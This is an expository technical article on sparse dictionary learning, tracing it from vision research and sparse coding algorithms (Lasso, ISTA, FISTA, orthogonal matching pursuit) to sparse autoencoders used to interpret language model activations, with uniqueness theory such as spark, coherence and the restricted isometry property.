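# Sparse dictionary learning and its link to sparse autoencoders

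## Sparse sums of atoms, from image patches to network activations

Sparse dictionary learning describes data as sums of a few reusable parts, which it learns from the data itself. Given a large collection of vectors, such as small patches of photographs, it searches for a set of directions such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of a handful of them. Neuroscientists and engineers developed the method from the 1990s on, first to model vision and then to compress, clean and repair images and sound. Since 2023, AI researchers have used a variant, the sparse autoencoder, to break down the internal activity of language models. They hope that the directions it finds correspond to concepts the models use.

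### The model

Write one data vector as y, a column of d numbers. The model is

y = Dx + noise.

Here the dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, and has length 1 unless stated otherwise. The vector x, with m entries, is the code of y, and each entry is the weight of the corresponding atom. Multiplying D by x adds up the atoms with those weights, and the noise term is the difference between y and this sum. The atoms with non-zero weight form the support of the code. "Sparse" means that the support is assumed to be small, at most k atoms, with k far below m.

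Most applications use an overcomplete dictionary, one with more atoms than dimensions (m greater than d). If D had exactly d linearly independent atoms, every y would have one exact code, usually with no zeros. Extra atoms make codes with few nonzero entries possible. They also give the equation infinitely many solutions, and sparsity is the criterion for choosing among them.

Two measures of sparsity are in common use. The l0 norm of x is the number of its non-zero entries, and the l1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. For example, x = (3, 0, −1) has l0 norm 2 and l1 norm 4. The l0 norm matches the definition of sparsity, but minimising it means searching through possible sets of non-zero entries, which is intractable in general. The Lasso and related methods therefore use the l1 norm as a convex substitute.

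Three different problems share the equation above.

| Problem | Known | Unknown | Origin of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | D and y | x | An engineer designs it as a measuring device |
| Sparse coding | D and y | x | Fixed beforehand, by choice or by earlier learning |
| Dictionary learning | Many vectors y | D and every x | The data |

In compressed sensing, x is the object of interest, and D describes the few measurements an instrument takes of it. The engineer can choose a D, often a random one, that makes x easy to recover. Sparse coding is the same computation, but the dictionary is given and may contain nearly identical atoms, which make recovery harder. Dictionary learning is harder than either because both D and x are unknown. Even a perfect solution is not unique, since reordering the atoms along with their weights, or doubling an atom and halving its weights, leaves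 Dx unchanged. Many papers use "sparse coding" to mean the joint problem of finding both D and x.

A small example shows the difference. Take three atoms of length 1 in the plane, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

- atom 1 = (1, 0)
- atom 2 = (−0.5, 0.866)
- atom 3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

Here d = 2 and m = 3, and any two of the atoms have inner product −0.5. Let the signal be 1 times atom 1 plus 0.5 times atom 2, without noise, so that y = (0.75, 0.433). Its code is x = (1, 0.5, 0), with a support of two atoms. The three atoms sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three weights does not change y, and every code of the form (1 + t, 0.5 + t, t) fits exactly. Sparse coding here means recovering (1, 0.5, 0) from the point (0.75, 0.433) when the three atoms are known. In dictionary learning, only a scatter of such points is given, and the task is to work out that there are three atoms and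 where they lie.

### Edges from photographs

The idea of learning the atoms came from vision research. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparseness alone could account for this. They took patches of 16 by 16 pixels (d = 256) from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest and fitted 192 atoms to them. They minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights, and got similar results from three different penalties, one of them the absolute value. The algorithm solved for each patch's code with the atoms held fixed, then adjusted the atoms slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches.

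After about 400,000 patch presentations, most of the atoms looked like small pieces of edge, localised, oriented and selective for scale. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of greatest variance, gives components that spread over the whole patch when applied to the same kind of data. The learned atoms matched the brain's simple cells reasonably well but not exactly. For example, they were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while simple cells have a ratio of about 2.

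Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images made from components they had chosen, including overlapping ones, and it recovered those components. For photographs, they had no known components to compare with the learned atoms, so the evidence that the atoms were meaningful was their similarity to independent recordings from neurons.

That first dictionary had 192 atoms for 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete by count alone. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied overcomplete dictionaries in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. They pointed out that when atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only those it needs for the given input, so the weight of one atom depends on which others are available. This makes the map from the input y to the code x nonlinear, even though the map from x back to y is linear.

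### From word vectors to transformers

Twenty years later, researchers applied the same model to language. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that a program assigns to a word based on the words that occur near it. An ambiguous word such as *tie* gets a single vector, although it may mean a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is close to a sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, each weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. They derived the result from a simplified statistical model of how text arises. To test it, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the vectors. With ten merged pairs, the predicted and learned vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would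 mean the same direction). With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

Infinitely many sets of vectors sum to the vector for *tie*, so knowing that it is a sum of sense vectors does not identify the senses. Arora and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by making all words share one dictionary, so that the clothing atom in *tie* also had to serve for *jacket* and *shoe*. They used about 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, with at most five per word, and fitted them with K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning algorithm. The five atoms for *tie* lay near words for clothes, league seasons, goalless scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singer atom is an error, and the last one or two atoms for a word were often wrong in this way.

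Word vectors are the same in every sentence. Inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the vector at a word's position changes from layer to layer as the network adds information from the context. These internal vectors are the network's activations. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues fitted y = Dx + noise to the activations of BERT, a language model with 12 layers and d = 768. They learned one dictionary for all layers, allowed only non-negative weights, and computed each code with an iterative solver for the l1 problem.

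One atom came to represent *left* in the sense of departing. At the input layer, its weight was no higher for the verb than for other uses of the word. At layer 4, a classifier using only this weight separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A copy of BERT trained further to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. Other atoms corresponded to runs of adjectives, or to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets. These examples were selected, so they show that such atoms exist but provide little evidence about the typical atom.

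### Why activations might be sparse sums

Yun and colleagues worked from the hypothesis that activations are sparse sums. A year later, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave a fuller argument for why they should be, and set out two ideas that most later research in the area relies on.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French, has its own direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's value. The features may be complicated non-linear functions of the input. Only the step from the feature values x to the activations Dx is linear.

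Early evidence came from word vectors, where *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and got something close to the activations for a picture of both. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, lists studies that found directions for place, time and the truth of a statement. These studies are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they find single directions, while the hypothesis is about the whole vector.

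Researchers also use the name "linear representation hypothesis" to mean different things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that activations are linear sums of features from the claim that a linear readout can recover each feature's value. Dictionary learning needs only the first claim, but the second becomes important when an encoder that uses little compute has to recover those values.

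The other idea is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A network could therefore represent many more than d features if it tolerated some interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity of others. This interference does little harm when features are rarely active together.

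Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the output. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Other toy networks arranged features in triangles, like the three atoms in the example above. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks.

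Superposition would also explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This had frustrated attempts to interpret networks one neuron at a time. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions do not overlap.

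Under both hypotheses, the activations have the form given at the start of this section. They are a sum because features are represented linearly, and D is overcomplete because of superposition. The vector x is sparse because only a few features are assumed to be active on any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features, or k ≪ d ≪ m in the notation used here. In a toy model, the experimenter can read D from the network's weights, but in a trained language model, as Shi and colleagues note, the directions are unknown and have to be estimated. The task is therefore dictionary learning rather than either of the easier problems.

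### Sparse autoencoders

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) drew this conclusion explicitly in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They assumed that activations are sparse sums of unknown true feature vectors and aimed for a dictionary in which every true feature has an atom close to it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network with one wide hidden layer that computes the code x from y in a single pass and rebuilds y from x, instead of solving for each code separately. They applied it mainly to two small open models, Pythia-70M (d = 512) and Pythia-410M (d = 1,024). To score an atom, they had a language model describe the text that activated it and use that description to predict the atom's activity on other text. The learned atoms scored well above individual neurons and principal components in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with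 depth and had almost gone by the last layer.

A few weeks later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic published a more detailed study, *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors and closely examined one with 4,096 atoms. They called the problem "mathematically identical" to classical dictionary learning and tried several classical methods before settling on the autoencoder. They chose it because it scaled better and because they worried that an iterative solver might be strong enough to extract features that the network itself cannot access.

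Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms. Fewer than 300 atoms were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some atoms had very specific meanings. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge and was active on pictures of the bridge as well as on text about it. But about 65% of the atoms in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

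The equation has hardly changed in thirty years, but people now also use it to interpret language models. An engineer who cleans up a photograph with a learned dictionary can judge the photograph, so it matters little whether a different set of atoms would have worked as well. But if a researcher reads the atoms as a language model's concepts, a different set would be a different finding. Templeton and colleagues concede that they have no ground truth to optimise for, and that reconstruction accuracy and sparsity are only a proxy for what they want.

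Signal processing has theorems on when a sparse code is unique and when the data determine the atoms, and Cunningham and colleagues cite classical theory as a reason to expect their method to recover true features. But those theorems assume that the data really are sparse sums, that the dictionary's atoms do not overlap too much, and often that a particular solver is used. This leaves open which guarantees still hold when y is the activation vector of a language model, a one-pass encoder computes x, and nobody has seen the true D.

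## Finding the code when the dictionary is known

Most dictionary-learning algorithms solve the sparse coding problem, in which D and y are known, for many data vectors each time they adjust the atoms. The hard part is finding the support, because once it is known, ordinary least squares gives the weights.

### Why exact search is too slow

The l0 problem has three common forms. The first minimizes the number of atoms while keeping the error below a limit, the second minimizes the error using at most k atoms, and the third minimizes the squared error plus a fixed penalty per atom used. Trying every support (the set of atoms used) solves all three, but a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 3.6 × 10²⁹ supports of ten atoms.

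In 1995 Natarajan proved that the version with an error limit is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP. No such method is known, and none exists unless P = NP. The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a sparse coding problem. The puzzle is to decide, given d objects and a list of triplets of them, whether some of the triplets together contain every object exactly once. Each triplet becomes an atom with a 1 in the rows of its three objects and 0 elsewhere, and y is a column of d ones. Each atom can fill only three entries of y, so an exact code needs at least d/3 atoms. A code with exactly d/3 atoms is possible only if the chosen triplets don't overlap, in which case they solve the puzzle.

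Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) found in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* that the published proofs do not cover the version with a penalty per atom. One proof, for example, rescales the problem by a power 1/p, which is undefined at p = 0. They adapted Natarajan's construction to prove that this version is NP-hard for penalties below 3 (in the scaling of that construction) and left larger penalties open. They also showed that requiring non-negative weights makes none of the three versions easier, because the code that solves the puzzle contains only zeros and ones. The non-negative codes that sparse autoencoders normally use therefore do not avoid the difficulty.

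Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard for worst-case dictionaries. But when a dictionary's atoms overlap little, an efficient method may find the sparsest code every time, under conditions that the next section gives. Efficient methods either replace the l0 norm with the l1 norm or pick atoms one at a time.

### Replacing the count with a sum

Basis pursuit, introduced by Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, chooses the code with the smallest l1 norm among all those that fit y exactly:

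minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to Dx = y.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Each weight can be written as the difference of two non-negative numbers, which turns the l1 norm into a sum of 2m variables. Linear programming theory guarantees a solution with at most d non-zero weights, however many atoms there are. An older approach chose the exact code with the smallest sum of squared weights, which has a simple matrix formula. When Chen and colleagues applied this approach to a signal made of a single atom, it spread the signal over many atoms.

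Real data contain noise, and fitting y exactly would mean fitting the noise too. The Lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed for statistical regression, minimises the squared error while keeping the l1 norm below a chosen bound. An equivalent form, which Chen and colleagues call basis pursuit denoising, puts a price on the norm instead:

minimise ½‖y − Dx‖² + λ‖x‖₁.

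The penalty λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches that of basis pursuit.

Tibshirani uses a picture of two weights to explain why bounding the l1 norm produces weights that are exactly zero, and not just small. The codes whose l1 norm is below the bound fill a square with its corners on the axes. Codes with equal squared error lie on ellipses around the least-squares fit. As an ellipse grows, it often first touches the square at a corner, where one weight is zero. If the bound applied to the sum of squared weights instead, the square would be a disc, which has no corners, and the ellipse would hardly ever first touch it exactly on an axis.

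The algebra for a single atom leads to the same conclusion. Let a be the weight of a unit-length atom and b its inner product with y. Expanding the square, the objective is

½a² − ab + λ|a| + a constant.

For positive a, the slope is a − b + λ, which is zero at a = b − λ. That solution is valid only if b exceeds λ. For negative a, the same argument gives a = b + λ, valid only if b is below −λ. If b lies between −λ and λ, the objective rises in both directions away from zero, so the best weight is exactly zero. Together these cases make up the soft-threshold rule,

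a = sign(b) · max(|b| − λ, 0),

or max(b − λ, 0) if weights must be non-negative. With a squared penalty, the slope of the penalty vanishes at zero, so even a tiny b earns a non-zero weight. An l0 charge gives yet another rule, the hard threshold, which leaves b unchanged if it is large enough and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

If all the atoms are perpendicular to each other, the Lasso splits into a separate problem for each coefficient, and one round of soft thresholding solves them all. In an overcomplete dictionary, the atoms cannot all be perpendicular, so the problems do not separate and the solver has to iterate.

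### ISTA and FISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, reduces the general Lasso to a series of one-variable problems. Several groups of researchers arrived at it independently. *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) derives it by replacing the squared-error term with a simpler quadratic that equals it at the current code and is never below it. This quadratic has the same curvature L in every direction and no products of different weights, so adding the l1 penalty leaves m separate problems, each solved by a soft threshold. L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD for the bound to hold. Minimising the quadratic plus the penalty then can't increase the original objective, because their sum is never below the objective and equals it at the current code.

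Starting from x = 0, each step of ISTA does the following:

1. Compute the residual r = y − Dx, the part of y that the current code leaves unexplained.
2. Take the inner product of every atom with r, which gives the vector Dᵀr.
3. Add Dᵀr/L to x.
4. Soft-threshold every entry of the result at λ/L.

The calculations below use the three-atom example from the first section, where y = (0.75, 0.433) and the true code is (1, 0.5, 0). If negative weights are allowed, (0.5, 0, −0.5) also fits y exactly with two atoms. Basis pursuit would return this code instead of the true one, because its l1 norm is 1 rather than 1.5. With non-negative weights, the true code is both the sparsest exact fit and the one with the smallest l1 norm. All the calculations use non-negative codes.

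For these atoms L is 1.5. Take λ = 0.1. The inner products of the atoms with y are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so the first step gives (0.433, 0, 0). Atom 2 is in the true support, but this step misses it because its overlap with atom 1 cancels its own contribution to the inner product. Once atom 1 accounts for part of the signal, the residual has a positive inner product with atom 2, and the second step gives (0.578, 0.078, 0). The third gives (0.652, 0.152, 0). Each later step removes a third of the remaining distance to (0.8, 0.3, 0), and after the tenth both weights are within 0.01 of these values. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder closely resembles a single such step, as a later section discusses.

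Beck and Teboulle proved that after n steps, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by n. Their faster variant, FISTA, improves this to a constant divided by n². It takes the same step, but from a point a little beyond the current code, in the direction of the last move:

z = xₙ + ((tₙ − 1)/tₙ₊₁)(xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

The numbers t start at t₁ = 1 and follow tₙ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₙ²))/2, so the extra push is zero at first and approaches the full length of the last move. This adds very little computation to each step. If R is the distance from the starting code to the solution, the excess after n steps is at most LR²/(2n) for ISTA and 2LR²/(n + 1)² for FISTA. Guaranteeing an excess of at most LR²/1000 therefore takes 500 steps of ISTA but only 44 of FISTA. These are worst cases, and ISTA did far better than its bound on the three atoms. In Beck and Teboulle's tests on blurred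 images, though, FISTA was faster by several orders of magnitude.

### Picking atoms one at a time

Greedy methods build up the support directly, without a penalty. Mallat and Zhang published matching pursuit in 1993. It starts with an empty code and the residual r = y, then repeats three operations:

1. Find the atom whose inner product with r is largest in absolute value (or largest and positive, for non-negative codes).
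2. Add that inner product to the atom's weight.
3. Subtract the atom's new contribution from r.

Matching pursuit stops when it has used its quota of atoms or when the residual is small enough. If the atoms are perpendicular, k steps recover a code with k atoms exactly. Otherwise, each new atom can spoil the fit of the earlier ones. On the three-atom signal, matching pursuit first gives atom 1 a weight of 0.75, then gives atom 2 a weight of 0.375. It then raises atom 1 to 0.9375, atom 2 to 0.469, and so on. The support is right after two steps, but the residual only halves at each step, so the weights approach 1 and 0.5 without reaching them.

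Orthogonal matching pursuit removes this back-and-forth. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, changed the update so that the residual stays perpendicular to every atom chosen so far. After each choice, the algorithm refits all the chosen atoms to y by least squares, or by non-negative least squares if the code must be non-negative. It therefore never picks the same atom twice and uses k atoms in k steps.

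It needs two steps on the example. The first picks atom 1 with weight 0.75, leaving the residual (0, 0.433). The inner products of the three atoms with this residual are 0, 0.375 and −0.375, so the second step picks atom 2. Fitting atoms 1 and 2 together gives weights of 1 and 0.5 and a residual of zero.

### Shrinkage and how to repair it

ISTA converged to (0.8, 0.3, 0), although the signal has no noise and the true code (1, 0.5, 0) fits it perfectly. The solver worked correctly, but the objective is lower at the wrong weights. At λ = 0.1, the true code has zero error and a penalty of 0.15. The Lasso's code has a squared error of 0.04, which adds 0.02 to the objective, and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 0.13. Shrinking the weights lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error term.

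This effect is called shrinkage. With perpendicular atoms, the Lasso reduces every surviving weight by λ, whatever its size. Here the reduction is 2λ, because atoms 1 and 2 point partly away from each other, so lowering both weights together changes the weighted sum of the atoms relatively little. Reducing both weights by the same amount lowers the larger by 20% and the smaller by 40%, so their ratio changes too. Tibshirani interprets this bias towards small weights statistically: the Lasso finds the most probable code if the weights come independently from a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If the active weights in the data are usually large, that assumption is wrong and the estimates will be too low.

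The usual fix is to keep the Lasso's support (the atoms with non-zero weight) and refit their weights to y by least squares, without the penalty. In the example, this recovers the true code if the support is right. The table shows the effect of raising the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Lasso code | Squared error | Code after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.98, 0.48, 0) | 0.0004 | (1, 0.5, 0) |
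| 0.1 | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 0.04 | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| 0.3 | (0.45, 0, 0) | 0.28 | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| 0.8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | (0, 0, 0) |

Atom 2's coefficient reaches zero at λ = 0.25. At larger λ, refitting cannot restore atom 2 and gives atom 1 the same weight that orthogonal matching pursuit gave it after its first step.

Tibshirani's data on prostate cancer patients show how much the Lasso can shrink weights. The task was to predict the level of a blood marker from eight measurements. The Lasso and an exhaustive search for the best subset kept the same three measurements, so the search's weights are the ones that refitting without the penalty would give. Those weights were 0.65, 0.25 and 0.28, compared with 0.56, 0.10 and 0.16 for the Lasso.

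### Choosing the penalty

Chen and colleagues recommend λ = σ√(2 ln m) for unit-length atoms, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of y. The inner product of pure noise with one atom has standard deviation σ, and the largest of m such products is typically close to λ, so this threshold removes nearly all of them. For 4,096 atoms, λ is about 4.1σ. With perpendicular atoms, the Lasso then also shrinks every genuine weight by 4.1σ, which is a large error. The rule also requires knowing σ, but for a network's activations the "noise" is whatever the sparse model fails to describe, and nobody can measure that separately.

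Another option is to choose the penalty that predicts held-out data best, but this tends to let in too many atoms. In one of Tibshirani's simulations, three of eight predictors had a real effect, and the penalty was chosen using an estimate of prediction error. The Lasso selected all three in 95.5% of runs, but selected only those three in just 2.5%. Best-subset search found the exact set more often, in 24% of runs, but included all three in only 53.5%. Refitting after the Lasso would have given the irrelevant predictors larger weights too.

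Orthogonal matching pursuit has no penalty to set, but it needs a stopping rule. It misses atom 2 if it stops after one step on the three-atom signal, and it fits the noise if it takes too many steps on noisy data. One rule is to stop at a fixed number of atoms, which is easy to interpret but assumes that every input contains the same number. Another is to stop when the error falls below a limit, which lets the number of atoms vary but again depends on knowing the noise level.

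### Cost per input

Almost all the computation in these methods is multiplication by D or its transpose. With d = 512 and m = 4,096, one such product takes about 2 million multiplications. Each step of ISTA or FISTA needs up to two products, so a hundred steps take up to about 400 million multiplications. Orthogonal matching pursuit needs one product and a small least-squares fit per chosen atom, or about 20 million multiplications for ten atoms. Its advantage shrinks as codes become denser, because a code with 300 atoms takes 300 steps and the least-squares fits also grow. A one-pass encoder needs only one product, or about 2 million multiplications.

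Greedy selection was also faster in most of the timings that Chen and colleagues published, which came from a 1990s workstation. Matching pursuit took 0.67 seconds on a short signal made of two tones, while basis pursuit took 7.5 seconds. On a signal resembling a recording of a gong, they took 51 and 448 seconds. Basis pursuit was faster on one signal, a tone of varying frequency added to a steady one, taking 150 seconds against 183.

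Solving a separate problem for every input is now practical for language models, at least at moderate scale. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran FISTA on activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. But training a sparse autoencoder can take billions of activation vectors. At that scale, there is a strong argument for using an encoder, because solving a separate problem takes a hundred or more times as much compute per vector.

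### When atoms are correlated

Greedy selection is fast, but it commits to atoms early. Chen and colleagues tested a signal made of two cosines with nearly equal frequencies, using a dictionary that also contained cosines at frequencies in between. Matching pursuit first chose one of these intermediate atoms because it resembled both tones, then used its remaining steps to correct for that choice and never found the original two. Basis pursuit, which considers all the atoms together, identified both frequencies correctly.

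Refitting the weights does not fix this, because orthogonal matching pursuit never discards an atom. Chen constructed a signal from ten perpendicular atoms in equal amounts and added 1,014 decoys, each containing a little of the whole signal plus a component of its own. With the signal scaled to length 1, its inner product with each decoy is 0.45 and with each correct atom only 0.32. Orthogonal matching pursuit therefore picks all the decoys before any correct atom. The example is artificial, but the decoys work in the same way as the intermediate tones. Each partly resembles the whole combination, so it matches the signal better than any single correct atom does.

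The Lasso can give an unstable code when two atoms are similar. If the atoms are identical, any division of a positive weight between them gives the same error and the same l1 norm, so the objective does not determine the code. If they are nearly identical, there may be a single best code, but a little noise can change which of the two atoms it contains. *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* lists highly correlated predictors among the cases where the Lasso can give unsatisfactory results. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared weights, which favours sharing the weight between similar atoms. This makes the code more stable but less sparse, and it does not identify which of the two atoms was really present.

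## When a sparse code is unique

In the three-atom example, the exact codes of y = (0.75, 0.433) are (1 + t, 0.5 + t, t). If negative weights are allowed, three of these codes use only two atoms each, so it is impossible to tell from y alone which of them produced it. The three codes are (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, −1).

Basis pursuit picks the second, because the l1 norm is the sum of the distances from t to −1, −0.5 and 0, which is smallest at t = −0.5. Orthogonal matching pursuit has a tie at both steps, so it can return any of the three, depending on how the program breaks ties.

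Whether a signal can have more than one sparse code depends on the dictionary D. Signal processing uses three properties of D to rule this out: spark, mutual coherence and the restricted isometry property. All three concern the code when D is known. The next section covers whether data determine D itself.

### Spark

*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) bases its uniqueness result on the spark of D, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals the zero vector. The three atoms sum to zero and no two of them are parallel, so their spark is 3. A dictionary that contains the same atom twice has spark 2. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most d +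 1. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* that dictionaries with random Gaussian entries reach this maximum with probability 1.

A code with fewer than spark/2 atoms is sparser than any other code of the same signal. To prove this, let x and x′ be two different codes with Dx = Dx′. Then D(x − x′) = 0, so the atoms at the non-zero entries of x − x′ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least as many of them as the spark. But x − x′ cannot have more non-zero entries than x and x′ have together. So if x has fewer than half the spark, x′ must have more than half.

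The limit cannot be raised. In a smallest dependent set of atoms, some weighted sum of the atoms is zero. Moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two codes for the same vector, and the number of atoms in each is about half the spark. For the three atoms, this gives atom 1 + atom 2 = −atom 3.

The theorem also lets us check a solution without a search. Any code with fewer than spark/2 atoms is the sparsest, whatever method found it. Bruckstein and colleagues find this surprising because, in most combinatorial problems, one can only hope to check that no small change improves a proposed solution.

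Finding the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code, since it means searching through sets of atoms. Spark also doesn't measure how close a set of atoms is to being dependent. Two almost identical atoms are still independent, so a dictionary can have a high spark even though a little noise is enough to swap one atom for the other in the code.

### Mutual coherence

Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Computing it takes one matrix product, DᵀD. For the three atoms, μ is 0.5.

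Low coherence forces the spark to be high. Suppose a weighted sum of s atoms is zero, and let c be the weight that is largest in absolute value. Now take the inner product of the whole sum with that weight's atom. The atom itself contributes c, and the other s − 1 terms have to cancel it, but each is at most μ|c| in size. Therefore (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Together with the spark theorem, this makes a code unique if its number of atoms k satisfies

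k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Tropp (2004) proved in *Greed is Good* that basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both find the code under this same condition. The proof uses a more precise test, the exact recovery condition. Each atom outside the support is approximated by least squares, using only the atoms in the support. Both methods succeed if the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1 for every outside atom. For basis pursuit, this follows from replacing each outside atom in any other exact code with its approximation. The result still equals y, because y lies in the span of the support atoms, so it is the true code. Each replacement adds less absolute weight than it removes, so the true code has the smaller l1 norm.

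When the support is atoms 1 and 2, atom 3 is minus their sum. The absolute weights add up to 2, so the test fails. When the support is atom 1 alone, each of the other atoms has weight −0.5 and the test succeeds. The coherence formula gives the same result, since it requires k to be below 1.5 and so covers only single atoms. Tropp shows that no better limit in terms of μ is possible, because the formula is exact for d + 1 evenly spread atoms in d dimensions. The three atoms are the case d = 2.

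Coherence can be far too pessimistic for other dictionaries, since it depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. Tropp gives the example of an infinite sequence of atoms in which atoms i and j have inner product (1/5)^|i − j|. Here μ is 0.2, so the formula guarantees recovery for only two atoms. But the overlaps shrink so quickly that one atom's total overlap with all the others stays below 0.5. Tropp's cumulative coherence μ₁(k) is the largest total overlap between one atom and k others, and recovery of k atoms is guaranteed if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. This sequence meets that condition for every finite k.

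An algorithm can fail to find a sparse code even when that code is unique. For signals of 1,024 samples and a dictionary that joins single-sample impulses to complex exponentials, μ = 1/32, and the general formula guarantees both uniqueness and recovery for codes of up to 16 atoms. Results specific to pairs of perpendicular bases guarantee uniqueness up to 31 atoms but recovery only up to 29. Tropp proved that whenever codes of a given size are unique but the exact recovery condition fails for some support, orthogonal matching pursuit does not recover the codes of some signals built on that support.

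These theorems assume that y is exactly a sparse sum. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) showed that recovery can be stable even when y contains noise, if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is suitably structured.

### The restricted isometry property

A dictionary has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order s, with constant δ, if

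(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most s non-zero entries, where ‖x‖² is the sum of squared entries. Multiplying by D then roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. The difference between two codes with k atoms each has at most 2k non-zero entries, so RIP of order 2k with δ below 1 makes such codes unique.

A spark above 2k also ensures that D never maps the difference between two distinct k-sparse codes to zero. RIP adds a minimum distance between the two signals, which matters when there is noise. If two atoms have an inner product of 0.99, for example, the squared length of their difference is only 0.02, compared with 2 for perpendicular atoms. This closeness does not lower the spark, but it makes δ at least 0.99.

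Candès, Romberg and Tao developed much of compressed sensing around this property in the mid-2000s. One standard result, which Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, summarises, requires δ to be below √2 − 1, or about 0.414, at order 2k. Basis pursuit then recovers every code with up to k atoms, and a version that tolerates noise keeps the error in proportion to it. A random dictionary very probably has the property if

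d ≥ C · k log(m/k)

for some constant C. The required number of dimensions thus grows almost in proportion to k, whereas a guarantee from coherence needs d to grow with k².

Checking a particular dictionary is much harder, because the definition covers every set of 2k atoms. This hardly matters in compressed sensing, where the engineer draws D at random and can rely on a theorem about random matrices instead of checking. There is no such theorem for a learned dictionary. A later section covers attempts to measure the property on trained sparse autoencoders.

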